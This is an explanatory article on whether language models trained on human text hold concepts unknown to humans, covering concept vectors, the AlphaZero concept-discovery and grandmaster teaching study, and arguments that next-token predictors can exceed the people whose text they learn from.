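# Whether language models trained on human text hold concepts unknown to humans

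## What would count as a concept unknown to humans?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of human writing to predict how a text continues. Researchers disagree about whether a program trained this way can hold concepts that no human has. The question first came up with board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess ideas from it that seem to be missing from human play, then taught some of them to four grandmasters. A language model starts from what people wrote, so the chess result does not automatically apply to it.

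Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps to solve a task and "unit" means that it includes nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. The definition covers both people and machines, and it leaves open whether a machine understands anything in the way a person does.

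### How a language model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build these systems in stages. Each system is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. At each point in a text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The weights come to encode whatever helps prediction, such as the rules of grammar and the capitals of Europe, without anyone writing these in. The result is a base model.

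Developers then train the base model further, often on selected examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Developers call the second kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Training on human text and preferences pulls a model toward what people have written or what they like, but an automatic check rewards any correct answer, even one the model reached by a strange method.

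### Concepts as directions

Each layer of the network turns an input text into a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that text. In a large model, the list has thousands of numbers, one for each unit in the layer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each would stand for one. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units. Researchers therefore look for a concept vector, which is a direction (a fixed mixture of the numbers) whose strength tracks how far a concept is present.

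Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the concept vector for "the sea" were (0.8, 0, 0.6). To measure the concept in an activation, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives their dot product. A sentence about a ferry leaving harbour might produce the activation (2, 1, 3):

0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4

A sentence about an unpaid invoice might produce (0.5, 4, −1), and the same sum gives −0.2, so the sea concept is almost absent. Adding five times the concept vector to this activation raises its score from −0.2 to 4.8. If later layers use this direction, the model should then write more about ships and water.

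Experiments of this kind have worked often enough that researchers usually assume concepts are directions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these experiments. In one, removing a direction made a model refuse far fewer requests, and adding it made the model refuse more. The paper also lists exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. A search for directions alone will therefore miss some concepts, as Schut and colleagues concede about their own method. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) instead treats concepts as curved surfaces and uses them to compare stages of training in the Tulu 3 models. The largest change came between the base model and the first round of further training, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly preserved the concepts that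 the previous stage had left in the late layers.

### What machines know and humans do not

Later work credits a simple picture of the problem to *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote by Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind. One circle represents what humans know, H, and another represents what machines know, M. The circles overlap, but part of H lies outside M, and part of M may lie outside H. This last region, M − H, is machine-only knowledge. The usual example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled the commentators and turned out to be very strong.

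A machine can outperform every human at a task without having anything in M − H. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A pocket calculator has only the first. Early chess engines also relied heavily on computing power, using it to apply chess knowledge supplied by their programmers. Schut and colleagues set computing power aside and group the other two as superhuman knowledge. This grouping is too coarse for language models, because a model trained on most of what people have published could easily draw a conclusion that nobody had drawn, which would be much less novel than a concept that nobody had. The following scale separates these cases.

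| Degree of novelty | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Known to specialists | Some people know it, most do not | Piano tuners stretch the octaves slightly; many pianists have no idea |
| Collective knowledge | It follows from what people have written, taken together, though no one person holds it | Hundreds of passengers' complaints about late buses jointly point to one badly timed traffic light |
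| New connection | A link between known concepts that nobody had made | The first suitcase with wheels |
| New algorithm | A procedure for a familiar task that no human had designed or used for it | Giving change by counting up from the price, in a town where everyone had always subtracted |
| New concept | A unit of knowledge that no human had and that is not a short combination of known ones | "A 30 per cent chance of rain", to people who have only luck and fate |
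| Concept beyond human grasp | A concept that people could not learn even with help | A railway timetable, to the dog that takes the train every morning |

The line between a new connection among familiar concepts and a new concept is blurred. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a mermaid is new to anyone who has never heard of one but still easy to understand, because it is made of a woman and a fish. In chess, a newly found idea may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, and yet be new in the positions where it applies. Schut and colleagues add that any description in words will make a new concept look old, since words carry old ideas with them. The test is therefore whether a short description is enough. If people need a page of explanation and a good deal of practice before they can use an idea, it makes little sense to call it a combination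 of things they already had.

Pierucci and colleagues are concerned with the most extreme case, distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of their case is a counting argument. A layer of just 100 units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the number of ways to sort those states into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Human descriptions of any manageable length can pick out only a tiny fraction of these groupings. The argument is correct but shows very little about actual models, because almost all of the groupings are arbitrary and no network uses them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that whether models have such concepts is an empirical question.

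### Five tests for a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria: researchers can reliably locate the candidate concept, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to interpret it keep failing while its structure stays stable. These criteria are too lenient to show that a candidate is knowledge. One of their hypothetical examples, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a letter. It could meet the first two criteria without being useful to anyone, though it would fail the third because anyone can describe it. If a concept has to help with a task, a candidate needs to pass five tests.

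1. The model represents it. A measurement on the activations picks it out repeatedly, including in texts that played no part in finding it.
2. The model uses it. Changing the activation along the candidate direction has a specific effect, larger than that of a random direction of the same size. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which internal features matched properties of the input neatly and had little influence on the computation.
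3. The model gains by it. Without it, answers to some task with a right answer get worse. This rules out quirks such as the meaningless word in a prompt that completely changes a model's reply. There the model responds to something that people do not, and it is a defect.
4. No human had it.
5. It is not an artefact of the method. Anwar and colleagues describe cases in which one unit seemed to stand for different things depending on which collection of texts the researchers examined. A search through thousands of candidates will also turn up coincidences, so the final check needs fresh data and a procedure fixed in advance.

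The fourth test is the most awkward to apply because it requires proof that no human has the concept. It also requires a decision about whose knowledge counts. One expert's surprise is weak evidence, since a colleague may already know the idea. The knowledge of all living experts would be a better standard, but nobody can question them all, and they could not put some of what they know into words. The written record is easier to search, but it omits most practical skill and contains a great deal that no living person has read. A claim to have found a new concept should therefore require that no sign of it turns up among experts or in the written record. Even then, further searches can add to the evidence but cannot prove the claim.

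Chess is one of the easiest fields in which to estimate H, because players have recorded their games for centuries. Schut and colleagues could use grandmaster games for their estimate. Medicine and ordinary conversation have no comparable archive. Languages also divide the world differently. Russian speakers must choose between two words for what English speakers call "blue", and Korean has *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly through shared experience. A concept that seems alien to researchers in California could therefore be common in Seoul. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that a model may favour the concepts dominant in its training data.

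Researchers can also miss concepts that have no human label, because most methods start with a label, such as "truthful" or "sentimental", and search the model for whatever matches it. Pierucci and colleagues suspect this is why interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, keeps finding familiar concepts. If they are right, the lack of confirmed cases so far is weak evidence that there are none. Their own examples of unknown concepts are hypothetical.

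### Do models' concepts resemble human ones?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines form different concepts, and expect differences even where the two seem to agree. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and Hewitt and colleagues think the name hid how the machine's concept differs from ours. They propose new words for machine concepts. They don't expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models grow, even though models have already become much more human-like. They argue that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but will widen again once machines pass it.

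There is good evidence that language models' concepts resemble human ones. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, was right 80 per cent of the time after one worked example and 89 per cent after 24. The researchers then compared how close together 67 models placed the same concepts internally. The better models had similar arrangements, while those of the weak models varied widely. In LLaMA3-70B, the closeness of two concepts also matched people's ratings of how similar they are, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement), against 0.46 for an older technique based on word vectors. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports a resemblance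 in learning too, with language models fitting the way people learn logical rules better than models with logic built in did.

A more sceptical view is that models have no concepts to compare with human ones. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), what people call a model's concepts are statistical clusters of words, without the experience and education behind human concepts. One of the experiments by Xu and colleagues is evidence against the crudest form of this view, in which the model is just a lookup table. They paired a description with a nonsense label, and the model at first repeated the label. As they added correct examples of *other* concepts, the model began to give the right word instead. The experiment does not settle whether human concepts need lived experience, though they do not if a concept is defined as a useful unit of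 knowledge.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of a difference between models and people. The study asked 21 models, including leading ones from early 2026, to list what comes to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", and sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and word association. The estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97, but no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38. Larger models did no better, and the models were more like one another than like humans. Yet when models were asked to rate words directly on dimensions of this kind, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human level. So the models have much of the relevant information but don't bring it up unprompted, which suggests that they differ from people more in what they tend to mention than in which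 concepts they have.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had people and five models, all since superseded, rate 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. They then used the ratings to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. The larger models came closer to the human pattern, but gaps between models and people remained, and were widest in animacy, emotion and socialness.

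Hardly any of this bears directly on M − H, the concepts that a model holds and humans don't. Xu, Chlapanis and Hong and their colleagues all used words that people already have, so they measured how closely models and people agree on concepts they share. A model could agree with people about every noun in the dictionary and still hold a concept they lack, or misjudge "justice" badly and hold no new concepts. Agreement between models does not help much either, since two models might share a concept that no human has.

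*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's activations, although it never saw a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another strong chess network, built on the same kind of architecture as language models. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers, which drive its superior play, with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may hold new concepts instead, or only the intermediate calculations needed to choose a move. The AlphaZero result shows that human-like concepts can arise without human data, presumably because they help in winning the game, so a model that has such concepts did not necessarily copy them from people.

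## How were unknown concepts found in AlphaZero?

The search for unknown concepts in AlphaZero grew out of earlier work on known ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers at DeepMind and Google and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied which human chess concepts the program had learned. They used formulas that score a position on one concept, such as king safety or whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted linear probes, which predict the score from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, at every layer and at many points in training. For many concepts, the probes could predict the score well only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Their predictions typically improved through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off or got worse. The researchers also broke the activations down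 into recurring patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Schut and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the earlier study, searched those later layers for unknown concepts. They could not use probes, because a probe needs a formula or labelled examples, and nobody can provide either for a concept that no human knows. Instead they used AlphaZero's ranking of lines of play.

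### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network computes a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will end. The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations. It follows one move after another from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined, gets the network's policy and value for that position, and uses the value to update the averages of all the moves that led there. Then it returns to the start and repeats. At each branching point it takes the move with the highest score on a formula that Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives for AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero:

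score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose a position has only two legal moves and c is 1. The search has tried the first move 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the second 20 times, with an average of 0.05. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first scores 0.186 and the second 0.193. The search therefore tries the second move next, even though its average value is lower.

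AlphaZero starts training with random weights and plays against itself. The training algorithm adjusts the network to predict each game's result and the move probabilities found by the search, so the network gradually learns to produce immediately some of what the search works out slowly. This makes it reasonable to look for concepts inside the network. The search still matters a great deal, though. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, puts its contribution in the related Go program AlphaGo Zero at around 2,000 Elo points. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent.

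### From better and worse lines to a vector

A rollout is one line of future moves that AlphaZero explores in its search. For each starting position, Schut and colleagues compared the rollout that AlphaZero chose with others that had lower values or fewer visits in the search. They assumed that some concept usually explains the choice. The chosen line might increase a concept, such as piece activity, or avoid one, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them could be arbitrary.

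They then looked for a vector v that separates the two lines at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activation t moves into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the worse line, T is the length of the line, and the dot is the dot product. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Minimizing it pushes most entries to zero, which is meant to leave out irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

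Suppose the layer had three numbers. One move in, the chosen line gives (3, 1, 2) and the worse line (1, 1, 1), a difference of (2, 0, 1). Two moves in, the two lines give (4, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1), a difference of (2, −1, 0). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as printed, so a working version must require some minimum gap, say 1. Both (0.4, −0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0) give a gap of exactly 1 at both steps. The first has an L1 norm of 0.8 and the second 0.5, so the method picks the second, which gives the layer's other two numbers zero weight.

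A real layer has thousands of numbers, while one position supplies far fewer inequalities, so some vector will nearly always fit. Finding one is hardly evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues made a coincidental fit less likely by adding worse lines that branch off from the chosen one after one move, two moves and so on. They also checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Even so, better lines have no obvious feature in common. When Poupart trained a single linear classifier to tell Leela's best lines from worse ones across many positions, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of at most 0.58, where guessing would give about 0.5. A vector that separates the lines in one position may well not do so in any other, so the method depends mostly on the choice of positions and the filters applied afterwards.

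### Where to look

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, which they expected to be complex. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They then kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policies preferred different moves. An idea that AlphaZero learned late could still be one that people already knew.

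To choose the layers, the researchers fed 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and compared positions from its own games with positions from grandmasters' games. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. For example, if each activation in a layer had three numbers but all the activations lay on one plane through the origin, the rank would be 2.

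| Layer | Rank, grandmaster games | Rank, AlphaZero games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games vary in about 5 per cent more directions than human games do, and in layer 23 in about 3 per cent more. The input shows no such difference, so more varied positions do not seem to be the cause. The team searched these two layers for concepts. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the number of directions, or rank, reflects every kind of variation, including kinds that don't improve play.

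### Two filters

The first filter tested teachability, which is whether a learner who lacked the concept does better on unseen cases after seeing examples. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher on the vector than a worse line did. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose top-ranked move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. They trained the student to imitate the finished program's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

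After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on a concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The filter is a weak test of novelty, though, because almost any chess idea would be new to the student it uses. In the results that the team plots, that student is AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a version at that stage as having only crude estimates of what the pieces are worth, and that version lost all 100 of its games against the version at 32,000 steps. Even on random positions, the student trained on prototypes improved more than the one trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good chess lessons in general, whether or not a single idea connects them.

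The second filter was for novelty. From the activations for each set of games, the team extracted a basis, a list of independent directions that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild other vectors. They then tried to rebuild each candidate from the first k directions of the human basis, and again from the first k of AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error using the human basis) − (error using AlphaZero's basis)

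Suppose the candidate is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the first direction in human games is (1, 0, 0), and the first in AlphaZero's is (0, 1, 0). Rebuilding the candidate from the human direction leaves an error of 0.8, while using AlphaZero's leaves 0.6. The human error is larger by 0.2, so the candidate is closer to AlphaZero's play. The team kept a candidate only if the human error was larger for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 vectors, the two filters together would leave 17 or 18. A candidate could pass by a small margin, so "novel" here means only that it is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

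### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then gave the prototypes to four grandmasters as puzzles. The researchers kept individual results anonymous, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had helped write the earlier study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge.

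Each player worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they chose moves without help. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no name or description for the concepts. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

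| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 puzzle |

The paper gives the fourth player's later score as seven out of 15, but the published gain of 6 percentage points fits seven out of 16 (44 per cent) better. Either way, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

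One of the phase 1 puzzles illustrates the task. White has a bishop to bring into play, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but with the black pawn on h6, the shelter around Black's king is weaker. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count, without getting an immediate checkmate. White carries on developing pieces and stands better because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

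In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3, and called the idea useful but "not natural".

After the lessons, the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. A drop could be as small as solving two of a concept's puzzles before the lesson and one after it. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles may have been harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players may have overthought their answers. Seeing a solution did not always make an idea easy to use. One comment on a revealed solution was that the idea was very nice but "hard to spot".

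### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

Luck is a possible but not very good explanation for the gains. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the changes were eight rises and two falls, all in whole puzzles, for a net gain of 11. By the usual formula, the standard error must then be at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors from zero. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

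A real improvement could still have come from something other than the concepts, because the study had no control group. No player solved two rounds of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, and none studied its answers for one concept and then took a test on another. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might start to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but it doesn't replace a control, especially since the team did use one when the student was a network, comparing concept lessons with random ones. The network result is better evidence that the examples teach something, but even there the benefits spread to random positions.

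The scoring could also give a player no credit for a move as good as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's preferences are sometimes close to arbitrary. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that in one opening, the Ruy Lopez, two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while two others gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred another. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. A player's score could therefore rise just from learning AlphaZero's style. In the concept study, the team did exclude pairs of lines with similar values, and in at least one published example they say that only AlphaZero's plan keeps White's advantage. Grading the answers with an independent engine would show how many of the "wrong" moves were worse than AlphaZero's.

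*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes probably the most damaging criticism, that a strong player often knows the relevant idea, and even notices it in the position, but rejects the move after missing something several moves later. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king is a standard idea, for example, but it is hard to see that the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 and fails with it on h7. If this is right, the puzzles mostly measured calculation, and AlphaZero's advantage came from computing power, which Schut and colleagues had meant to exclude.

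The student experiment gives a partial answer, because it compared the top-ranked moves of two networks without any search. The student got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves on unseen positions, so at least part of what it learned from the examples is a pattern that a player can recognise without calculating the whole line. The grandmasters' ability to calculate also presumably changed little between phases. But a lesson could have taught them which lines to calculate, which is useful but not necessarily a new concept. A more direct test, following a proposal in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), would ask players to predict whether a given concept is present on a new board. Players could then show that they grasp the concept without having to find the best move.

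### Were the concepts new?

The novelty filter measured how AlphaZero's network represents human games, which can differ from what humans know. Players may understand a plan but avoid it because they think it is bad or too risky under time pressure, so it would be rare in their games and look new. Conversely, a position from a human game can activate a concept in AlphaZero that neither player had, so the filter could reject a concept that is new to humans. The grandmasters' reactions are more direct evidence of what humans know. They called some of the ideas "something new", although these were the opinions of four people about a small sample of puzzles.

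Schut and colleagues make fairly modest claims about the novelty of these concepts, which they say often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against human principles, such as not trading a queen for less valuable pieces. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, giving less weight to material and switching more readily between the two sides of the board. They also tried to interpret the concept behind the bishop puzzle by linking it to human concepts in a graph. It was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but knowing this isn't enough to work out when to play the move. They concede that it may be unclear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, or why they form one distinct concept.

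This is good evidence of new connections between known concepts, at least for these kinds of position. The case for new concepts is weaker. It rests on a strong player being unable to find the moves from a short description, which the blogger's point about calculation could also explain.

The claims became more cautious between the 2023 preprint and the 2025 journal version. In the preprint's summary, Schut and colleagues said that top experts could learn the concepts. In the published abstract, they call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, and in the article they add the breakdown by concept and the admission about priming players to look for odd moves. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games and the players' individual answers are private. According to *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline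 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attempts to teach people knowledge from superhuman chess programs are still rare.

### What the method needed

The method depended on four things that chess and AlphaZero provided. Self-play let the program develop ideas without copying them from people, and it produced a series of weaker versions that could serve as students. Search produced better and worse lines from the same position. The value estimate was used to tell them apart, which gave the team a relevance signal, a way to separate the concepts that improve play from everything else the network represents. The record of grandmaster games let the team compare AlphaZero with human players. A base model comes with a much larger human record, the text it learned from, but pre-training doesn't provide self-play, search or a value estimate.

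## Can a model that predicts human text know more than its authors?

Unlike AlphaZero, a base model learns only from what people wrote, so one might expect it never to know more than they did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transcendence* that people have aims of their own, such as answering a question or winning a game, while a model trained on the results is optimized only to match the distribution of what they produced. A perfect match would reproduce human answers with human mistakes, so the model might be expected to equal an expert at best.

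This argument treats the model as an imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that pre-training requires the model to predict what a particular person will write next, which is harder than imitation.

### What the loss rewards

The training algorithm scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is

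loss = −log₂ q

The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. Training lowers the average loss over all the text. Suppose a clerk at a river mouth notes every hour whether the water is flowing "out" or "in", and 80 per cent of the entries are "out". A model that always gives "out" a probability of 80 per cent has an average loss of 0.72 bits. At 50 per cent the average would be 1 bit, and at 99 per cent it would be 1.34, because the loss on each "in" would be so high. If the model has no other information, it can't do better than to match its probabilities to the true frequencies.

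The model can also use the earlier entries. If it has learned the rhythm of the tides, it can predict the next word from the last few changes, and its loss falls almost to zero. The clerk may know nothing about tides and simply copy what a gauge shows, but the log still depends on the moon, so a model that captures the pattern predicts the log better than the clerk could. A perfect predictor therefore has to model whatever caused the text, at least to the extent that the earlier text contains evidence of it.

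Yudkowsky gives several examples in which predicting a text is harder than writing it. In one, someone multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and writes "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has just read 8,633 has to factor it. Yudkowsky concedes that no model will manage this for very large primes. In another example, researchers had to run an experiment to learn the results they report in a paper, so anyone who could predict those results from the methods section would know something the researchers didn't when they designed the study. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post, makes the same case with doctors' writing. A medical record might give the symptoms on Monday and the biopsy result on Friday, and on Monday the doctor can only guess that result.

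Authors also revise, and may spend hours on a paragraph, while the model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. The model may therefore need a faster way to arrive at the same words.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post accept that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but several dispute what follows from this. One points out that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Another notes that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real network will reach. Yudkowsky also infers that models probably don't think as humans do, because their task is different from being a human, and harder. One commenter replies that only the difference should matter to this inference.

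But the training signal can be extremely weak. Suppose a better grasp of chemistry raises the probability of the one word that reports an experiment's outcome from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss on that word falls by 2.3 bits, but if the paper has 8,000 tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.0003 bits per token. A network of limited size will usually reduce its loss more by learning to spell common surnames. An unknown concept is more likely to be worth the capacity it uses if it slightly improves predictions in millions of documents than if it settles one difficult question.

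A model that has learned such a concept may still not show it. If the clerk goes on to explain the currents by the river's mood, a good predictor should continue with that explanation. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person's mistakes correctly without being equally prone to them. A base model's answers can therefore understate what it represents, which is one reason to examine its activations as well.

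### People against models at predicting text

By 2022, even small models were better than people at predicting the next token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a website where 60 people guessed each token in passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. The players averaged 29 per cent accuracy across 18,530 guesses. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth of its size, beat every player. Practice hardly helped the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

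Some of the gap may have come from the format, because tokens are often fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

A single best guess also leaves out the rest of the probabilities, which affect the loss. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment the researchers showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by a small model, and asked how likely each was. The real token's probability can be calculated from how likely it is relative to each alternative. If a reader thinks it is three times as likely as one alternative and six times as likely as the only other, its probability is 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/6), or about 67 per cent. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum over all tokens from a sample of likely alternatives. People again did worse than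 GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. This result is less secure than the first because some participants found the scoring confusing, and anyone who is bad at stating probabilities will get a high loss even if they read well.

These experiments compared models with readers who had not written the passages and often knew little about the subject. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes much of the models' advantage to memory. For example, models predict names such as Tupelo much better than human readers, who can only predict them if they know the relevant facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that stored general knowledge may explain the result, and adds that a model could be excellent at this task and still plan badly. The comparison mostly demonstrates a breadth of knowledge that no single reader has,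 but none of that knowledge needs to be new to humanity, since plenty of people know facts like those about Tupelo.

### Better than every player it learned from

Zhang and colleagues compared models with the people who produced their training data. They use the word "transcendence" for a model that scores higher on some task than the best of those people. To look for it, they trained three small language models, with 50 million weights each, on games from the chess site Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500, on a scale similar to Elo. Each game was given as a string of moves followed by the result, with no rules, ratings or picture of the board. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

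The result depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses its less likely options. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it has learned. At lower temperatures, a program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At a temperature of 0.1, the first move's probability rises above 0.99.

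At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Weak players may play sensibly for most of a game, and they blunder in different ways, so their most common move is often a good one. To check this, they had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the 1,000-rated model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, as expected if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

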